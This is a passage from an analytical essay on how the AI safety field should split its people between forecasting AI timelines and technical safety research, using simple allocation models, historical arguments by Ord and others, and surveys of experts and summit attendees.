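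Even if forecasts recruit people, more precise ones may not recruit more. Another of Brundage's readers thought it had been valuable to show that the chance of AGI by 2100 is at least 10% rather than 1%, but cared much less whether the chance by 2050 is one third or two thirds. Vendrov also thought people could better spend their next hour on questions other than timelines. Forecasts can also attract the wrong people, since some may respond to an early date by trying to build AGI themselves.

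### Cases of forecasts changing decisions

To show that a forecast changed a decision, we would ideally know what someone planned beforehand, which forecast they saw, and that nothing else important changed at the same time. Very few public cases meet that standard.

It is difficult to trace grants to a funder's AI timelines because those timelines usually come with many other beliefs. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that mistaken timelines were "in control of funding" at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere in effective altruism. It cites Cotra's 2020 estimate, which put the median date for AGI about 30 years away. It seems plausible that a large funder with such a forecast would give less to urgent AI projects. But the same paper also makes this accusation about estimates of how dangerous AI would be, and a low estimate would also have reduced funding. To separate the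 two effects, we would need an example of a grant that Open Philanthropy refused or delayed because of its timelines.

A newer case is also hard to attribute to timelines. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund that will focus mainly on technical safety and governance. Shorter timelines could explain the change, but so could greater donor interest in AI or an increase in good AI projects applying for money.

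The effect of timelines on laws and company policies is even harder to isolate, because the people who write them also respond to lobbying, accidents and competitors. According to Ord, White House officials considered the risk that chip restrictions would eventually strengthen China's industry, but were focused on shorter timelines. If that is right, the restrictions may be the most important decision that a view about AI timelines has influenced. But Ord doesn't say how he knows, and the officials had other reasons for the restrictions, including the military uses of chips. Altman used a grid of timelines and takeoff speeds to explain OpenAI's strategy, but the company had set out to build AGI years before he drew it.

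The evidence is better for personal plans, because people can say why they changed them. Ord is the clearest example. He names a book he had ruled out writing and the probability that made him reconsider, although he doesn't say whether he will write it. He says his forecast had discouraged him for years, more than it should have. A reader who had heard his argument as a talk said it might have substantially sped up a major life decision, but didn't say which way they decided.

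The leader of PauseAI US says she has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out to be worse. If her account is accurate, the forecasts changed what these people did. But she doesn't name them or say how many there were, and because she campaigns against talking about timelines, she is more likely to notice the failures.

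There is also a well-documented case in which a new forecast changed nothing. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an early takeoff, in April 2025. According to one of its authors, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time his median moved to 2028, the draft was nearly finished, and the team kept the dates because changing them would have been a lot of work.

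## Does the small size of the field justify the division of effort?

The small size of the AI safety field doesn't justify any particular division of effort within it. It is a good reason to think one more person would do a lot of good, but that person could work on interpretability, policy or forecasting. The right number of people for each subject depends on how quickly it runs out of useful work and how much its results help the rest of the field. Under one fairly natural assumption, the best shares are the same for a field of 100 people as for one of 1,100, but under another they change with size, though not always in the same direction.

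### What Gleave's remark supports

When AI Impacts asked Adam Gleave in 2019 whether it was worth spending significant effort on AI risk, he said yes, at the margin, because the effort going into safety work as a whole was "still in absolute terms quite a small number". He thought a few more people could have a lot of leverage, especially if they got other AI researchers to take safety problems more seriously. He wasn't discussing how to divide those people among subjects.

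The small size of the field doesn't settle how to divide effort between forecasting and technical work. It can be used to argue that the field needs more forecasters, but also that it can't spare anyone from technical work.

The model behind Hanson's proportionality rule makes this clearer. Suppose $x$ people work on timelines and takeoff and $y$ on technical safety, out of $N$ in total, and that the value of their work is

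$$V = a\ln x + b\ln y, \qquad x + y = N,$$

where $a$ and $b$ say how much each kind of work matters. The next forecaster adds about $a/x$ and the next technical researcher about $b/y$. The best division makes these equal, so

$$\frac{x}{N} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The share of forecasters does not depend on the size of the field, $N$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, forecasters should make up 10% of the field, which means 10 people out of 100 or 110 out of 1,100.

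The size of the field still affects how much good the next person does. In a well-divided field, she adds $(a+b)/N$ whichever kind of work she chooses. That is 11 times as much in the field of 100 as in the field of 1,100. So Gleave's point holds in this model, but it doesn't help us decide how to divide the effort.

If only 4% of the field are forecasters when the best share is 10%, the next forecaster adds about 2.7 times as much as the next technical researcher, at either field size. A field of 100 people with four forecasters achieves as much as a field of 97 with the best share. At McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year, the technical field adds those three people in about two months. If only 1% were forecasters, the loss would be equivalent to about 13 people.

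#### Why logarithms?

The model assumes that every doubling of effort brings the same benefit. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect this in a field with many separate problems. Suppose ten problems take about a month each, ten take about ten months each, and ten take about a hundred months each. People who start with the easiest will finish the first group after about 10 months of work, the second after another 100, and the third after another 1,000. If hard problems are no more useful to solve than easy ones on average, each tenfold increase in effort brings roughly the same benefit.

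Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so he also tried the opposite assumption, that people work on every problem at once. One simulation had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He also found roughly logarithmic patterns in real data, including drug approvals and the history of research.

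Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than all the others. With a few dozen people, timelines and takeoff research may still be near its beginning, and technical safety could turn out to depend on one very good idea. The formula also gives a field with no forecasters a value of minus infinity, which is wrong. It is a reasonable guide to modest changes in the split, but not to whether the field needs forecasters at all.

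### A model in which size matters

The logarithmic model treats forecasting and technical work as two separate piles of value. Strategy research is supposed to work differently, by helping other people choose better problems. Suppose $x$ people do strategy research and everyone else does direct work, so that

$$V = (N - x)\left(1 + \frac{Gx}{x + k}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the most that strategy research could add to other people's effectiveness, and $k$ is the number of strategists needed to achieve half of that. If $G = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, strategists can make everyone else at most 50% more effective, and ten strategists make them 25% more effective.

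The best number of strategists is

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{Gk(N+k)}{1+G}} - k,$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With these values, a field of fewer than 20 people should have no strategists. The first one would make the others about 5% more effective, and 5% of fewer than 20 people is less than the one worker the field gives up. A field of 100 should have about 9 strategists, and a field of 1,100 about 51.

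The best number of strategists keeps rising as the field grows, because a useful finding helps everyone and a larger field has more people to help. It doesn't rise in proportion, because the early strategists have already done most of what strategy research can do. When the field grows from 1,100 people to 4,400, the best number rises only from 51 to about 111. The best share of people working on strategy climbs from nothing to just over 9% in a field of around 90, then falls to 4.6% at 1,100.

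All of this is an illustration. Nobody has measured $G$ or $k$, and other values give quite different answers:

| $G$ (largest possible gain) | $k$ (strategists for half the gain) | Best number out of 100 | Best number out of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 22 (2.0%) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 25 (2.3%) |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 51 (4.6%) |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 88 (8.0%) |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 76 (6.9%) |
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 146 (13.3%) |

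In four of the six rows, the best share is lower in the larger field. In the other two it is higher, because a field of 100 is too small to justify any strategists. So even someone who accepts this kind of model needs some idea of $G$ and $k$ to say which way the share should move.

The 4.6% in the third row is close to the share of AI safety staff who work at timelines and takeoff organisations (about 4%), but this is a coincidence, not evidence that the field is the right size. The values of $G$ and $k$ are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and $x$ stands for all strategy research, which includes more than timelines and takeoff.

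The exact number of strategists matters little once there are a few. With the values in the third row and 1,100 people, having 25 or 100 strategists instead of 51 lowers the total value by about 2%, while having none lowers it by 26%. If strategy research works anything like this, people should worry much more about whether anyone is doing it than about whether the number is 40 or 80.

The model assumes that strategy research helps. Bad strategy research could send a whole field in the wrong direction, which would make $G$ negative and the best number zero.

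### Early direction in a growing field

A common argument for putting extra people into strategy while the field is small is that they can shape everything the field does later. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, worked out when this is true, starting with a reason to wait that he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on a distant risk may find that she chose the wrong risk or approach, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

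Some work is more valuable when done early. Examples include training people, recruiting more of them, and what Ord called course setting, which means finding out that the field is heading the wrong way and changing direction. He thought an hour spent improving the field's direction or growth could easily be worth ten times as much early on. He therefore recommended more of this work over the next decade, and more direct research on particular risks in the decades after that.

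Strategy research is clearly course setting, and Ord counted his own essay as an example. But the decade he had in mind ended in 2024. He also relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which he took to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. So by his own schedule, the argument that supported giving strategy a large share of the effort in 2014 now supports moving people into direct work.

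After writing the essay, Ord added a reason for doing some direct work early, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's work will have mattered more. Suppose the field will have done 1,000 person-years of direct work if AI arrives early and 10,000 if it arrives late. With logarithmic returns, an extra person-year is worth ten times as much in the early case. Even if the chance of early arrival is only one in eleven, direct work done now is worth twice as much as the same work left for later, because the later work counts only if AI arrives late.

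#### How much does a delay cost?

The field's growth is a weaker argument for doing strategy work early than it seems. Suppose a field of 100 people grows by 27% a year for ten years, and a strategist finds a way to make everyone 5% more effective. Most people join after year five, so only about 23% of the decade's work is done in the first five years. If she makes her discovery at the end of year five instead of at the start, the field still gets about 77% of the benefit.

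Early direction matters much more than that only if people find it hard to change course later, and they often do. In his 2026 essay *Broad timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. If it turned out that half of them should be doing something else, redirecting them would be far harder than persuading Dafoe alone would have been. Those people would have to retrain, and their employers would have to find new projects and perhaps new funders.

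Some timelines and takeoff research might produce findings of that kind. A finding that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion might qualify, because it would affect which institutions people build and what they train for. A new median date for AGI probably wouldn't, since people can adjust to it fairly quickly.

#### The case for strategy research

In *A case for strategy research* (2019), Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued that work on existential risk needed more strategy research than it was getting. They divided research into levels that follow in order: deciding what to value, working out how best to pursue it (strategy), and working out how to carry out each part of the plan (tactics). They thought it was still unclear which actions would reduce existential risk and which would increase it. Acting on a poor strategy can do lasting damage, for example if someone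 approaches the wrong policymakers and makes the whole subject look foolish.

In their model, the total value of research at each level follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because nobody has sorted out the questions, then speeds up as each good answer raises several new ones. It slows again when the remaining questions are very hard or need information that doesn't exist yet. By then, the next person usually does more good at a more practical level. They advised working at the highest level that is still sensitive to new information.

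In this model, the best split depends on how mature the research is, and a small field can be mature. Timelines and takeoff research may be in two phases at once. Measuring AI capabilities seems to be in the middle phase, since each new result gives forecasters something else to test. Estimating the date of AGI seems closer to the late phase, because the evidence that would narrow the range may not exist until AGI is close.

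Rozendal and colleagues had a stake in the answer, because their article also explained why Convergence, a new strategy research organisation, should exist. But they acknowledged that if human-level AI is likely to come soon, acting on a current best guess may be better than building a careful strategy. They weren't willing to assume that it would come soon, a position that was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now. One of their reasons was that hurried work, such as raising the alarm without nuance, can do harm in the long run.

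A sceptical commenter suspected that this type of research had already found nearly all the big considerations it could reliably find. Plenty more might exist, but he doubted anyone could find them this way. He told the team they could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years.

Seven years later, he seems to have been at least partly right. The most useful results in timelines and takeoff research, such as METR's time horizon, have come from gathering data. However, Rozendal and colleagues had said that good strategy research would need a lot of such data. They preferred a definition of strategy research broad enough to include gathering it, so they can also claim the time horizon as a success.

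### How many people are enough?

Forecasts are close to what economists call a public good, because one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. When METR publishes a new time horizon estimate, thousands of people can use it without any extra work by METR. The number of forecasters should therefore depend mostly on how many questions need answering, and a field that doubles in size doesn't have twice as many questions about when AGI will arrive.

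Using the results takes time, however. If 1,100 people each spend one hour of a forty-hour week keeping up with forecasts, they use a total of 27.5 FTEs. That is more than the lowest estimate of the number of people producing the research. A forecaster who saves others time by summarising the evidence well may do more good than one who produces another estimate.

A very small group also has trouble checking its own work. Suppose each qualified reader has a 10% chance of noticing a given mistake. Three readers would catch it 27% of the time, and twenty would catch it 88% of the time. Because the chance depends on the number of readers, 4% of a tiny field can be too few even when 4% of a large field is enough.

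This seems to be a problem for timelines and takeoff research. One reader of *Broad timelines* on LessWrong praised the AI Futures Project's model but complained that it was "limited to a handful of thinkers". AI Impacts' study of technological jumps has had little independent checking, and the Forecasting Research Institute's misworded probability went unnoticed until an outside critic spotted it. Any of these results might have reached policymakers before outsiders had checked it.

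A few more people could make a large difference here, and they wouldn't have to be full-time forecasters. An economist who spends two weeks looking for flaws in a model of the intelligence explosion uses about 0.04 FTE. The shortage of checking is therefore a good argument for paying for reviews and replications, but only a modest one for permanently assigning a larger share of staff to this work.

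Forethought offers a different reason for having people ready in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century's technological progress squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If AI speeds up events this much, officials won't have time to commission research when they need it. They will have to rely on existing research, and it will help if they can phone someone who understands it. Ord's nearsightedness argument assumes that people can do the work later, which they can't in this situation.

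### People aren't interchangeable

Both models assume that anyone can do either job equally well. In practice, an excellent interpretability researcher may be a mediocre forecaster, and a historian who judges old data on technology well may have nothing to contribute to a machine-learning team.

Suppose an engineer could produce 10 units of interpretability research a year or 3 units of forecasting, while an economist could produce 1 unit of interpretability research or 6 of forecasting. Moving the engineer into forecasting makes sense only if a unit of forecasting is worth more than 3.3 units of interpretability research. For the economist, the threshold is 0.17 units. Anywhere between those two values, a twentyfold range, the engineer contributes more by working on interpretability and the economist by working on forecasting.

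Someone can think that the field has too few forecasters and still advise most technical researchers to stay in technical work. Rozendal and colleagues made a similar point about moral philosophers, who may do best to stay in their field even if an additional person would generally do more good elsewhere. Gleave similarly said that how much good is lost when someone moves into safety research depends on who that person is. The loss could be high for someone already working hard to do as much good as possible, and lower for a typical AI researcher who wasn't choosing work on that basis.

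If most forecasters come from economics, history or statistics, many of them would never have worked on alignment, which weakens the complaint that timelines research takes people away from technical safety. The complaint is stronger when a forecasting group hires a skilled machine-learning engineer, as groups that run capability tests usually have to. Funders can still move money freely between the two kinds of work, but money matters less when good people are scarcer. Leaders who attended a private summit on existential risk in 2026 broadly agreed that good people were scarcer than money in AI safety.

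### Does forecasting run out of useful work sooner?

Some people expect the returns to forecasting to fall faster than the returns to solving technical problems. This is plausible because there are a limited number of ways to ask when AGI will arrive, and one careful summary of the evidence gives readers most of what they can get from ten. Technical safety has more separate problems, and solving one often reveals several more. But people who make this argument tend to offer it as a hunch, and nobody seems to have measured the returns to either kind of work.

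If they are right, the best split does depend on the size of the field. Suppose the returns to forecasting are logarithmic, while the value of technical work grows with the square root of the number of people, so that four times as many researchers achieve twice as much. If the best number of forecasters in a field of 100 is 10, then in a field of 1,100 it is 34, and their share falls from 10% to about 3%. The logarithmic model gave a constant share only because it assumed that returns diminish in the same way for both kinds of work.

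However, forecasts go out of date in a way that proofs about training methods do not. An estimate of AI's time horizon is outdated within months, so some forecasters are needed just to keep estimates current. How many are needed depends on how fast AI changes and hardly at all on how many people work in AI safety. The need for updates therefore justifies a minimum number of forecasters, but that number becomes a smaller share of the field as the field grows.

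### What surveys of experts and leaders say

No survey seems to have asked AI safety leaders how many people should work on timelines and how many on technical safety, but three come close enough to be useful.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction or other activity "will reduce existential risk the most", they most often chose interpretability, evaluations that test a model's behaviour from outside, and governance research. Timelines research was not among the favourites. A few experts disagreed with the aim of the interviews because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which matters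 because MIRI did much of the early work on intelligence explosions.

Forecasting did much better in *Expert Survey* (2025), in which 53 experts rated technical research areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability. The two scores were multiplied to measure promise, with a maximum of 25. The top-ranked approach was about forecasting AI capabilities. The survey's summary lists "understanding emergence and scaling laws" among the most promising areas, which is probably the same item or a closely related one. This research involves predicting what abilities a model will gain as developers make it larger, which is narrower than predicting when AGI will arrive.

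The ranking is fragile because each expert rated only some of the areas. In *Expert Survey*, several of the top areas appear to have had only four ratings each. One area near the top scored 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving it a promise score of 20.19. If one of the four experts had rated its importance a single point lower, its promise score would have been 19.13, the same as that of tests of AI's hacking ability, which ranked a few places lower. The survey also left out how many people already work on each area, so an area rated important and tractable may already have all the people it needs.

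The 2026 summit produced the survey closest to this question. Its organisers asked attendees whether, on the current margin, the community should "direct more or less resources" to various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 people agreed to make their answers public. The average was +0.78 for the risk that a group of people uses AI to seize power, and −0.14 for the risk that a misaligned AI does so. A separate question asked attendees to choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were at the top, while technical safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15%.

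One reader objected that the survey question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed total and answered how to divide it among the risks. Others may have voted for more of nearly everything because they thought everything should grow, which is closer to Gleave's view. The averages combine both kinds of answer, so a funder can't tell from a score of +0.78 whether to move money or raise more. The attendees were also a selected group, and before answering, some had read memos that argued for giving more attention to human power grabs.

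Essays that attendees wrote for the summit suggested broad agreement that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting which one will happen. But their forecasts were linked to how they wanted to spend the money. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.
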